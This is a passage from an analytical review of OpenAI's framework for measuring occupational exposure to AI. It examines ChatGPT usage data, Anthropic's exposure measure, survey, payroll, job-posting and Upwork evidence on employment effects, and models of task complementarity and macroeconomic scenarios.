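Richmond first shows the overhang for the 22 broad occupational groups into which the US government sorts all civilian jobs. These groups cover almost the whole labor market, including construction workers and cleaners as well as programmers and accountants, so a group's inclusion in the chart doesn't mean its jobs are endangered. Each group has one bar for theoretical exposure and one for realized exposure, and larger occupations count for more in the group's average.

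Business and financial operations come first on the chart, followed by computer and mathematical jobs, management, and office and administrative support. Personal care, construction and extraction, and building and grounds maintenance come last. The chart is probably ordered by theoretical exposure, because Richmond singles out legal, education, and office and administrative jobs when discussing actual use, but legal jobs rank sixth and education jobs tenth. Richmond gives food preparation and serving as an example of a field with little use.

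Richmond writes that the three fields with notable use are seeing "more and more" of it, but data from a single half-year can't show growth. The report also stresses that use lags behind what is possible in every group, but this result is built into the formula, because realized exposure can never be higher than theoretical exposure.

Outside evidence on legal work suggests the opposite. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, matched about 790,000 work-related conversations from a public collection of ChatGPT logs to O\*NET tasks. Among conversations from the US, legal services had the lowest use relative to its size of any white-collar field. An earlier study of Claude conversations found the same.

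The public logs include conversations with models as old as GPT-3.5, so lawyers may have caught up since then. The logs also come from people who accepted free access to ChatGPT in a research project, who may not resemble its ordinary users. Richmond's cap could also matter. It makes law's use look relatively higher by reducing the lead of fields like programming, whose share of ChatGPT use far exceeds their share of working hours.

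### Use in the four categories

The table gives Richmond's averages for the four categories. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Category | Theoretical exposure | Realized exposure | Overhang, in percentage points | Realized as a share of theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs at high automation risk | 90.0% | 23.8% | 66 | 26% |
| Jobs that grow with AI | 72.4% | 22.7% | 50 | 31% |
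| Jobs that will reorganize | 67.1% | 14.9% | 52 | 22% |
| Jobs with less immediate change | 27.4% | 6.4% | 21 | 23% |

One of the report's key takeaways is that ChatGPT is used "about 3x more" in jobs more susceptible to automation than in jobs "facing less immediate pressure." The figures in the table give a ratio of 3.7 between jobs at high automation risk and jobs with less immediate change.

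In its web article, OpenAI uses a different baseline and describes ChatGPT use as roughly three times as prevalent in the most at-risk occupations as "across the workforce more broadly." This is a much stronger claim, and the averages don't support it. Average realized exposure for the whole workforce, weighted by each category's share of jobs, is about 13.5%. The average for jobs at high automation risk is 1.8 times that figure, 2.1 times the average for all other jobs, and 1.05 times the average for jobs that grow with AI.

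None of these comparisons gives a ratio of three. OpenAI may have counted use differently for the headline, for example without the cap, but neither publication explains the number.

### Does the pattern support the categories?

Most of the difference behind the "3x" claim comes from how Richmond defines realized exposure. Only exposed tasks count toward it, and jobs at high automation risk have 3.3 times the theoretical exposure of jobs with less immediate change. If ChatGPT use covered the same fraction of exposed time in every occupation, realized exposure would also be 3.3 times as high. The actual ratio is 3.7 because ChatGPT use covers 26% of exposed time in the high-risk jobs and 23% in the jobs with less immediate change.

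The "3x" claim mostly reflects the flowchart's first question, since low exposure alone puts an occupation among the jobs with less immediate change. Richmond adds that the difference in use holds even where AI can perform similar tasks in the less affected jobs. The closest evidence for this in the averages is the small gap between 26% and 23%.

Comparing the three highly exposed categories is a better test, because human necessity and demand separate them. Use reaches its highest share of what is theoretically possible, 31%, in the jobs that grow with AI. This is compatible with the framework, because developers could use AI for much of their work while their number grows if demand for software is elastic. It also means heavy use is not a warning sign by itself, since it is about as common in the jobs Richmond expects to grow as in those at high automation risk.

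ChatGPT use in the jobs that will reorganize is 22% of its potential, compared with 26% in jobs at high automation risk. This slightly supports the human necessity measure, since we would expect lower use if the need for a person slows adoption. At 26%, realized exposure in the jobs that will reorganize would be 17.7% instead of 14.9%. Missing company accounts or misclassified conversations could easily produce such a modest gap, especially in a category that includes lawyers and accountants.

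Richmond concludes more strongly that the uneven overhang validates the framework's core thesis, that exposure alone is a weak predictor of immediate pressure on jobs. The averages fit this poorly, because the four categories rank in the same order by theoretical exposure as by realized exposure. At this level, exposure predicts use rather well. A ranking of occupations by exposure alone, with no information on necessity or demand, would have passed the same check.

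More detailed usage data wouldn't solve this problem, because the categories are about employment. A tutor who plans lessons with ChatGPT might gain or lose students, and the conversations would look the same either way.

### Anthropic's measure of observed exposure

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, whose work Richmond cites, built a similar measure at Anthropic from conversations with Claude. Their *observed exposure* also starts with the 2023 task ratings and weights tasks by time. But a feasible task counts as covered once it passes a minimum amount of work-related use, whatever its share of US working hours. Covered tasks get full weight if Claude carries them out automatically and half weight if Claude only assists a person.

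This second step separates kinds of use that OpenAI's measure counts the same way. A bookkeeper asking how to record a refund and a company having AI record all its refunds would both count as use, but the company is much closer to replacing someone. Anthropic's data also include traffic from companies that have built Claude into their own software, while OpenAI's come only from consumer accounts.

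Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives come second, mostly because of this traffic from companies, and data entry keyers reach 67%. Cooks, lifeguards and bartenders are among the 30% of workers with zero observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory also find a wide gap between potential and actual use. In computer and mathematical jobs, AI could speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covers only 33%.

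The top of this ranking includes occupations that OpenAI's framework would probably put in different categories. Data entry keyers clearly face a high risk of automation. Programmers do much the same work as software developers, and OpenAI estimates that demand for developers' work is among the most elastic. In Anthropic's data, as in OpenAI's, heavy use therefore doesn't distinguish jobs that may shrink from jobs that may grow.

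Massenkoff and McCrory also compared their measure with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, but it did not correlate with the 2023 exposure scores alone. This is some evidence that usage data add information to exposure scores. The relationship is slight, though, and the projections are forecasts, so the comparison can't show that either the measure or the projections are right. OpenAI could repeat the comparison with realized exposure and with its four categories.

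### What workers report about their own use

A survey can avoid the main weakness of both companies' data by asking people what their job is. Bick and colleagues used four rounds of a nationally representative US survey, each with about 5,000 people, between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks for their occupation and marked which they did and which they used generative AI for.

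The survey answers differ a great deal from the chat data. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with measures based on ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, and found correlations below 0.4 between every pair of the four. The ten most common tasks made up between 46% and 61% of AI use in the chat data, but only 22% in the survey. Since realized exposure falls when conversations are concentrated in a few tasks, some of OpenAI's capability overhang probably results from the classification.

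The survey also raises doubts about who is using AI in the jobs at high automation risk. Adoption was highest in management and professional occupations, especially business, finance and computing. Clerical and administrative workers tended to use AI less than their exposure scores would predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that modest technology skills and compliance or privacy rules may explain this. Yet clerical jobs are among OpenAI's main examples of high automation risk, the category with the highest realized exposure.

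Both findings could be true if many of the people who use ChatGPT for clerical tasks are not clerks. Managers who once asked an assistant to write a letter or tidy up a spreadsheet may now ask ChatGPT. If so, clerical jobs could be under pressure even though the people in them rarely use AI. OpenAI's data can't confirm or rule out this explanation because they don't show who the users are.

Bick and colleagues conclude that measures of occupational exposure built from chat data, including the one by Massenkoff and McCrory, are "likely inaccurate." One of Bick's co-authors, the Harvard economist David Deming, also co-authored OpenAI's public usage dataset, so he is familiar with the data.

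### What outsiders can check with OpenAI's data

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a larger set of usage data, introduced in *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (OpenAI, 2026). It covers consumers' work-related use of ChatGPT in nearly 100 countries, divided into 165 work activities. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the data run from the first quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, so they include the half-year of data used in the framework. The license on Chatterji and colleagues' download page lets anyone reuse and adapt the data with attribution.

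Researchers can use these data to approximate realized exposure. They would match the US shares for each activity to O\*NET tasks, add official job counts and the 2023 task ratings, and supply their own estimates of how long each task takes. They could then test how much the results depend on the cap or on a broad activity such as editing, and compare the results with the adoption rates from the survey by Bick and colleagues, which are free to download. They could not reproduce OpenAI's measure exactly, partly because OpenAI has not published its time weights.

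Outsiders can also follow changes over time. Rijo reports that in the 74 countries with complete data, the ten leading activities' average combined share of work requests fell from 56.0% in early 2025 to 51.1% by the third quarter of 2026. If the same happened in the US, realized exposure calculated by Richmond's original formula would probably rise, because the most common tasks may already be above the cap. Their measured exposure would then stay the same when their share fell, while that of less common tasks would rise. An update could therefore show a smaller overhang even if people did no more work with ChatGPT.

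Falling shares also need careful interpretation. In the US, "interacting with computers", a category that includes programming, fell from 11.7% to 6.7% of work requests in the year to the first quarter of 2026. People may not be using AI less for software, because the release leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Some of the requests may have moved to Codex.

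Nobody can recalculate the four averages from the October data without a list of the occupations in each category. The data also measure shares of requests, not amounts of work. They show that advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of US work requests in a year, but not how many hours the advice saved or for whom.

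## What employment data show so far

Conversations with ChatGPT can't show whether anyone has lost work, so Richmond's US report also compares each category's unemployment rate in the first quarter of 2024 with the rate two years later.

| Category | First quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2026 | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs at high automation risk | 3.3% | 3.6% | +0.3 |
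| Jobs that will reorganize | 2.9% | 3.2% | +0.3 |
| Jobs that grow with AI | 3.5% | 3.8% | +0.3 |
| Jobs with less immediate change | 4.5% | 5.1% | +0.6 |

Unemployment rose most in the jobs that the framework classes as having less immediate change, where it expects the least pressure from AI. The increase was also largest there in relative terms, at about 13% of the starting rate, compared with 9% to 10% in the other categories. Jobs at high automation risk did no worse than jobs that could grow, so the figures don't support the framework's distinctions among highly exposed occupations.

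Richmond concludes only that it is still hard to link AI to the overall labor market, and that this could change rapidly. That is a fair reading, because the movements are small and the report gives no margin of error. About 27 million jobs are at high automation risk, so a 0.3-percentage-point rise in unemployment is roughly 80,000 people.

The choice of dates also limits the comparison. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the starting rate already reflects any jobs that AI eliminated in 2023. The period ended before OpenAI published the framework, so the table describes past changes rather than testing a prediction. But using the same quarter in both years removes seasonal swings, such as winter layoffs in construction.

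### Who counts as unemployed, and in which occupation

The unemployment rates come from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. People count as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it. Richmond assigns employed people to a category by their current occupation and unemployed people by their most recent one. A category's unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people in it divided by the total number of employed and unemployed people in it.

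An occupation's unemployment rate includes a bookkeeper who loses a job and looks for another, but it can miss a fall in hiring. Suppose an occupation has 967 workers and 33 unemployed people, a rate of 3.3%. In a normal year, 50 workers retire and employers hire 50 graduates. If employers hire only 20 because AI can do the rest of the work, employment falls by 3%, but the unemployment rate rises only to 3.4%. The 30 graduates who weren't hired have never worked in the occupation, so they don't count as unemployed there.

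Graduates who have never had a job have no most recent occupation, so they can't count in any category. Those who once had a summer job in a restaurant would count as unemployed restaurant workers, probably in the category with less immediate change. Similarly, a data-entry clerk who loses that job and moves to a warehouse counts as an employed warehouse worker and, if the warehouse job ends too, as an unemployed one. Some of the 0.6-point rise could therefore come from people whom AI kept out of office jobs or pushed out of them, though the table can't show how many.

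A proofreader who stops looking for work and retires early is no longer counted in the unemployment rate, and one who accepts lower pay or fewer hours still counts as employed. OpenAI acknowledges much of this in its web article, noting that AI's effects may appear first in hiring, entry-level openings, wages or the mix of work. If they do, unemployment by last occupation is a poor early warning for the jobs the framework singles out for monitoring.

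### Young workers in payroll data

The best-known evidence on hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), by three Stanford economists. They use records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They divide occupations into five groups, or quintiles, by β, the 2023 exposure score that gives half credit for tasks needing added software, and compare employment by age since November 2022.

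The data show no widespread job displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the more exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. That is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if their number had grown as fast as in the less exposed occupations.

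The study's headline figure of 19% is a gap between two groups of young workers, and the decline in exposed occupations was smaller. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Because 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the sample, even a large gap among them has little effect on total employment.

The headline figure has risen with each version, partly because the method changed. The relative decline was 13% in the first version, in August 2025, and 16% in the November 2025 version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used data to September. Both figures were adjusted for shocks that affect a whole firm, such as a fall in its sales. The 19% figure comes from a newer, simpler measure without that adjustment. By that measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

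Most of the change came from hiring. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both more and less exposed occupations, and at least as much in the most exposed. A change in hiring could easily fail to show up in Richmond's unemployment table, so the two results are compatible. Layoffs may still matter in some places. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from Hyman and colleagues of more layoffs among exposed, college-educated workers in California.

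Pay has changed much less, and trends in base salary differ little by age or exposure to AI. However, base salary leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions and stock, which matter most in many of the exposed, well-paid occupations.

The study also separates occupations by how people use Claude in them. In the main estimate, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on a measure of how much Claude carries out tasks itself. The difference shrank steadily with age. Where people mostly use Claude to assist their own work, the researchers did not find slower growth among young workers, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

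AI may be able to replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge from experience. For example, a new accountant knows the rules for recording a lease, which AI can also supply, while a senior accountant may know from experience which client tends to leave leases out.

### How much of the gap comes from AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused. Critics, including economists at Google, objected as soon as the first version appeared (Fortune, 2026).

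One rival explanation is that employers cut back on hiring because US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. When the Stanford researchers accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles stayed at about 18 percentage points. Their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

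The same measure suggests another reason for caution about the unemployment table. Construction jobs tend to be sensitive to interest rates and have little exposure to AI, so higher borrowing costs could have raised unemployment in the category with less immediate change and hidden an effect of AI in other categories.

Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation makes a much larger difference, cutting the 18-point gap to 9 points. In the sample of firms followed only since 2021, the gap falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. Perhaps something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt the prospects of recent graduates. But AI may also be most able to replace what people learn in college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

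The decline also began before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations surged relative to the least exposed, then began to fall. It has fallen about 30 percentage points from its mid-2020 peak. The first 13 points reversed the earlier surge, bringing relative employment roughly back to its 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022. It fell another 17 points over the next three and a half years, which a return to normal would not explain.

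The American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, casts more doubt on how far the result applies to the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the survey, which is within the margin of error. The results are similar for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed.

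Some of this difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. But ADP's sample also leans toward large firms, and young people who couldn't get an office job at one of them may have found similar work at a hospital, a school or a small company. The researchers warn against applying the size of the gap to the whole economy. Their earlier adjustment for firm-level shocks has also become less reliable. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the update, reports that the adjusted estimates still point in the same direction but now depend more on technical choices.

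AI is still a plausible part of the explanation. The gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile also fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states with the highest Claude use. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young, exposed workers in the US and the UK.

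### What employers advertise

Employers can also keep hiring for an occupation but change what the job involves, which neither unemployment nor payroll counts would show. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, looked for changes in both hiring and job content in a sample of about 9.4 million US online job postings, drawn from more than 188 million posted from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each posting and assess whether AI could substantially reduce the time those tasks take at the same quality.

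Average exposure in the postings fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. Wang and colleagues attribute 52% of the decline in average exposure since the third quarter of 2023 to changes in the mix of jobs advertised, such as a bank advertising fewer analyst jobs. They attribute another 39.5% to changes within jobs, such as the bank asking analysts for more client meetings and less report writing. The rest comes from both happening together.

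The changes within jobs fit the framework's idea that many occupations will reorganize. They also make any fixed list of an occupation's tasks less accurate over time. Shifts in the mix of jobs account for about 71% of the change among senior positions, while the change among junior positions is split more evenly between those shifts and changes within jobs. People starting a career may therefore find fewer openings in some fields and different work in the openings that remain.

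But average exposure had stopped rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so AI may not have started the change. Postings are also an imperfect sign of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to evidence that AI can lead employers to post jobs they are less intent on filling.

*Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Texas firms surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in May 2026 used AI, up from 40% two years earlier. Because adoption is recent, many employers may not have had time to change their hiring by the first quarter of 2026, when the framework's unemployment figures end.

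### Freelance work

Freelancers are mostly missing from payroll records, and the household survey still counts a freelancer who loses half their clients as employed. Yet AI could affect freelancers early, because a client can stop posting projects, while a company that wants fewer employees has to lay people off or wait for them to leave.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study with Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelancers. In the study, Chin and Richmond compared what people use ChatGPT for with what clients hire freelancers to do, and examined how project postings changed as AI use grew. They found that demand was shifting between services. Clients asked for AI skills in more kinds of work and combined tasks in new ways, and AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours.

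Larger projects help the freelancers who get them, but they don't show that freelancers as a group have more work. AI-related projects may be larger partly because clients now do the small ones themselves. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, reports that Upwork's managers told investors early that year that AI was reducing activity on contracts worth $500 or less. It also reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while average earnings per contract fell by 13%.

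Outside counts of Upwork projects suggest that beginners are losing the most work. Huxiu reports that entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for all projects. In 2025, the data firm Vollna found declines in 11 of 12 main categories, including 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking and 20% in translation. Nearly every category shrank, so some of the decline may reflect clients leaving Upwork for reasons unrelated to AI.

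Research comparing more and less exposed work on Upwork finds a smaller effect. Two UCLA researchers followed 49,610 freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts on the platform from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the most exposed categories. Freelancers' education, work history and client ratings also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. The UCLA Anderson Review explains that AI may narrow the gap between the output of experts and less experienced workers, so clients see them as more interchangeable. A translator could then remain fully employed but have to charge less, and the unemployment rate would not show the change.

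Experience may even be a disadvantage for freelance writers. TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay* describes an early study of 92,547 freelance writers on Upwork. In the first few months after ChatGPT's release, the number of jobs fell by 2% and monthly earnings by 5.2%, and the most experienced writers lost the most. In the payroll data, by contrast, experienced workers kept their jobs. Perhaps clients who buy a finished text care little about who wrote it, while employers also pay for judgment and knowledge of the company.

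These results raise a problem for the framework's estimates of demand for an occupation's output. A shop owner with ChatGPT may want twice as many product descriptions and write them all without hiring a freelancer. Demand for the descriptions would be very elastic, but demand for writers would still fall.

### Whether AI affects the high-risk group first

None of the outside studies sorts workers by OpenAI's categories, and their groups can combine occupations that the framework separates. In the Stanford study, employment fell among young workers in both customer service and software development. Under the framework, customer service has no strong need for a person, while demand for developers' work is among the most elastic. Software development is therefore a good candidate for growth under the framework, but so far it has employed fewer young people. It could still grow later, since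 the demand estimates allow customers two to three years to respond.

Other details in the payroll data fit Richmond's argument that exposure alone is too crude a measure. Employment of young workers rose in about 30% of the occupations in the most exposed quintile and did not rise in about 40% of those in the least exposed. Something besides exposure must explain these differences, though it may not be human necessity or demand.

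There is also indirect evidence that AI may affect workers across a wider age range in some of the high-risk jobs. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a college degree, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer that experience may protect these workers less. Several of OpenAI's examples of high automation risk, such as data entry and telemarketing, usually don't require a degree. The evidence is only indirect because low-degree occupations are a much wider group than the framework's 18%.

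OpenAI could test the framework more directly by combining its category for each occupation with the downloadable occupation-level results that the Stanford researchers update every month. It could compare how young workers' employment has changed since November 2022 across the three highly exposed categories, among occupations with similar exposure and similar shares of college graduates. If human necessity and demand affect jobs as the framework assumes, employment should have grown least or fallen most in the jobs at high automation risk.

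## What a list of separate tasks leaves out

The framework calculates an occupation's exposure by adding up its exposed hours, as if AI could take over one task without affecting the others. Richmond calls this a "critical limitation" and cites two working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Richmond writes that the effect of automation depends on where a workflow has bottlenecks and which tasks are complements. A bottleneck is the step that limits how much a worker can produce. Tasks are complements if doing one better makes the others more valuable.

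### When automating four tasks makes the fifth more valuable

A hypothetical market analyst writes one report a week. The job has five tasks of eight hours each: collecting figures, cleaning them, calculating trends, writing the text, and advising the client what to do. The client benefits only if all five are done correctly, because one wrong figure can make the advice worthless.

Suppose the analyst gets each of the five tasks right 90% of the time. The chance of a fully correct report is then 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. Now suppose AI takes over the first four tasks and gets each right 99% of the time, while the analyst still gives the advice.

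| | Analyst does everything | AI does the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct report if the advice is right 90% of the time | 59.0% | 86.5% |
| Correct report if the advice is right 95% of the time | 62.3% | 91.3% |
| Gain from better advice, in percentage points | 3.3 | 4.8 |

The same improvement in the advice is now worth almost 50% more, because errors elsewhere in the report rarely spoil it. The analyst also has 32 more hours a week to work on the advice. Economists use the term O-ring production for work in which an error in one part can spoil the rest. The term comes from a 1993 theory by Michael Kremer, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

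The gain depends on how reliable the AI is. If it got each of the four tasks right only 80% of the time, the chance of a correct report would drop to 37%, and the firm might have the analyst keep doing all five tasks, no matter how fast the AI was.

The analyst's theoretical exposure is 80%. If demand for the reports is inelastic and the occupation has no human necessity label, the framework rates it at high automation risk. The framework would give the same rating if the last eight hours went to filing paper copies, although a firm could do without the filing much more easily.

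Pay also depends on which tasks remain. According to research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, summarized in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), automating an occupation's less expert tasks raises the expertise required for the remaining job and its wage, while automating the expert tasks lowers both. An analyst's pay would probably rise if the filing were automated and fall if the advice were.

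### When automating the last task ends the job

Now suppose AI learns the analyst's tasks one at a time and costs nothing to run. Suppose also that the price of a report falls in proportion to the human hours it takes, and that clients always spend the same total amount on reports (a demand elasticity of 1 in absolute value).

| Tasks AI does | Human hours per report | Reports sold per week | Analysts needed |
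|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 32 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 24 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | As many as clients want | 0 |

Employment stays the same through the first four steps, so employment figures wouldn't show that the job is at risk. The fifth step eliminates the job even if demand for the reports rises, because producing them no longer requires an analyst.

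The framework can't show this drop. Richmond calculates the net employment effect of a 10% productivity gain on exposed tasks, which is a small move within the upper rows of the table. For this analyst, the calculated effect would be roughly zero each time. The human necessity label can identify a last task that is hard to remove, but only if law, physical work or a personal relationship protects it, not if AI just can't do it well yet.

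### Overstating and understating automation

Richmond adds that firms may adopt AI in "threshold-like or bundled ways" rather than smoothly. One possible reason is the time it takes to hand work back and forth. Suppose the analyst needs four hours to prepare work for the AI and four more to check the results. If AI can do only the third task, using it saves eight hours but adds eight, so the firm has no reason to adopt it. If AI can do the second, third and fourth tasks in one go, using it saves 24 hours and still adds only eight. An occupation like this could use little AI for years and then change quickly after a modest improvement in the technology.

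In the report's caveats, Richmond warns that the framework may overstate the risk of replacement and understate how far AI will help workers or change their jobs. The framework could also understate the risk of replacement, because a list of separate tasks leaves out how one task depends on another. The hypothetical office assistant in the earlier example spends seven hours a week sorting and delivering mail, which counts as unexposed because a language model can't handle physical mail. But if AI helps the company move its correspondence online, much of that mail will disappear.

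O\*NET doesn't record which tasks depend on one another, so it is hard to tell whether overstatement or understatement is the larger error. Overstatement is probably most likely in the 18%, where Richmond assumes that the remaining tasks won't keep people employed. Understatement is more likely in the 46%, where low exposure alone determines the category.

### Workers are taking on other occupations' tasks

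The task lists may also be changing. In July 2026, Chin and Richmond analyzed more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from US users in customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, law, marketing and sales. Unlike the framework's usage data, these messages came with the user's occupation, because the users had given their role when they signed up for ChatGPT Business. The messages came from the same users' individual accounts.

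A language model matched each message to one O\*NET work activity. Chin and Richmond counted an activity as generic if it resembled work common to most of the occupation groups, such as writing emails. Generic messages made up 61.5% of the total. Another 21.8% concerned the user's own occupation, and 16.8% concerned a different one. Excluding the generic messages, 43.5% concerned another occupation's tasks (16.8 divided by 38.6).

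That share was 77% in customer experience, 75% in design and 69% in human resources. Marketing and engineering tasks were the most common outside their own fields, making up 8.9% and 7.4% of messages from people in other fields, compared with 1.7% for design tasks. Among people outside marketing, the most common marketing task was developing promotional materials, such as social media posts and flyers, at 25% of their marketing-related messages. Calculating financial data was among the three most common finance tasks in all seven groups outside finance.

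The 43.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as generic. Chin and Richmond count editing as generic, but Bick and colleagues found that chat data tend to class too many messages as editing. If most of the misclassified messages concern people's own occupations, the true share of borrowed tasks is below 43.5%.

The study also has no record of what these people did before they had AI. Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) points out that the study can't separate new work from duties people already had. Among users with a typical number of messages, those in workspaces with two to five seats sent 18.9% of their messages about other occupations' tasks, compared with 16.3% in workspaces with more than 100. This may be because small companies have no specialist to ask, but their marketers, for example, may also have been fixing the website for years.

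### Which new tasks last

财联社's *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a follow-up that OpenAI's researchers published in September on which of these tasks people return to. The researchers used more than 1.5 million messages from April to July 2026 and followed about 6,200 workers over those months. Workers who had used ChatGPT for a particular task from another occupation had a 23.6% chance of using it for the same task the next month, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who hadn't.

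The chance of returning to a task the month after first trying it varied widely.

| Task from another occupation | Workers who used AI for it again the next month |
|---|---|
| Communicating with customers | 54.1% |
| Writing advertising or promotional copy | 44.2% |
| Creating marketing materials | 37.3% |
| Explaining financial information to clients | 15.0% |
| Presenting business information | 14.9% |
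| Legal research | 9.9% |

财联社 suggests that people return to tasks where mistakes do less harm. That is plausible, but they may also return to some tasks more because those tasks come up more often. Many workers write to customers every week and need legal research only a few times a year. A month is too short to tell these explanations apart.

东方财富网's *OpenAI研究：AI正推动员工承担更多跨职业任务* (2026) reports that tasks from other occupations rose from 13.1% of AI use in April to 25.9% in July among the workers the study tracked. According to 财联社, these figures cover only tasks from other occupations that the worker had already tried. If so, part of the rise is automatic, because the list of tasks a person has tried can only get longer.

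In messages about other occupations' tasks, people gave more background and asked for fewer explanations and instructions, which suggests that they want the work done more than they want to learn how to do it. A salesperson who gets a contract reviewed this way may not be able to judge the review, so someone with legal training may still have to check it.

### What moving boundaries mean for the categories

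OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) notes that jobs could broaden while their titles stay the same. Chin and Richmond cite Atalay and colleagues, who found that much of the long-run change in the content of work happened within job titles. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that when automation changes the cost of some tasks, firms may split a job into narrower ones or combine several into a broader one.

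The main difficulty for the framework is that one occupation's future may depend on what people in other occupations do. Richmond's method tends to give marketing occupations high demand elasticities, which count in favor of growth. But if salespeople and designers write the extra advertising copy themselves, companies could produce far more marketing without hiring more marketers. The salespeople's jobs would change too, although O\*NET might not list the new tasks for years.

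The evidence so far doesn't show that this is reducing the number of specialists. Chin and Richmond write that AI may help outsiders attempt a task while specialists remain critical for judgment and review. The low return rate for legal research also fits Richmond's view that lawyers' work needs a person. Clients are also combining tasks differently. In their November study of freelance work, OpenAI and Upwork found that AI-related postings covered a broader mix of work.

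OpenAI could use the same data to test the categories. If people outside an occupation increasingly use AI to do its tasks, month after month, its specialists may face more pressure than the occupation's exposure and demand suggest.

### Wages and workers who change occupations

The framework also leaves out most of what happens after an occupation shrinks. If a million workers in the two categories that may need fewer people lost their jobs and looked for work among the 68 million jobs with less immediate change, about 1.5% more people would be competing for them. Pay in those jobs could fall even if AI never changed the work.

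Korinek and colleagues include some of these effects in their model of the US economy up to 2030, published by the Anthropic Institute in September 2026. The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), whose tasks AI can automate or assist, and those in all other occupations, such as electricians, whom AI doesn't directly affect. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs look for new ones, mainly in the other occupations, and the search takes time.

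The model treats tasks as complements, much like the analyst's tasks. Spending on one task relative to another is proportional to their relative cost raised to the power 1 − σ, where σ measures how easily one task can replace the other. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, so if AI cuts the cost of a task to a quarter, relative spending on it falls by half (the square root of 0.25 is 0.5). A larger share of spending then goes to work that AI hasn't made cheaper, which helps to raise wages outside the cognitive occupations.

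| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Effects on workers by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment 0.1 percentage points higher |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Cognitive employment 4% lower |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed. Cognitive wages 11.5% below the path without AI, other wages 34% above it |

Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) explains the scenarios' assumptions. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own. In the extreme scenario, AI outperforms people at nearly all knowledge work and creates essentially no new jobs to replace those it eliminates.

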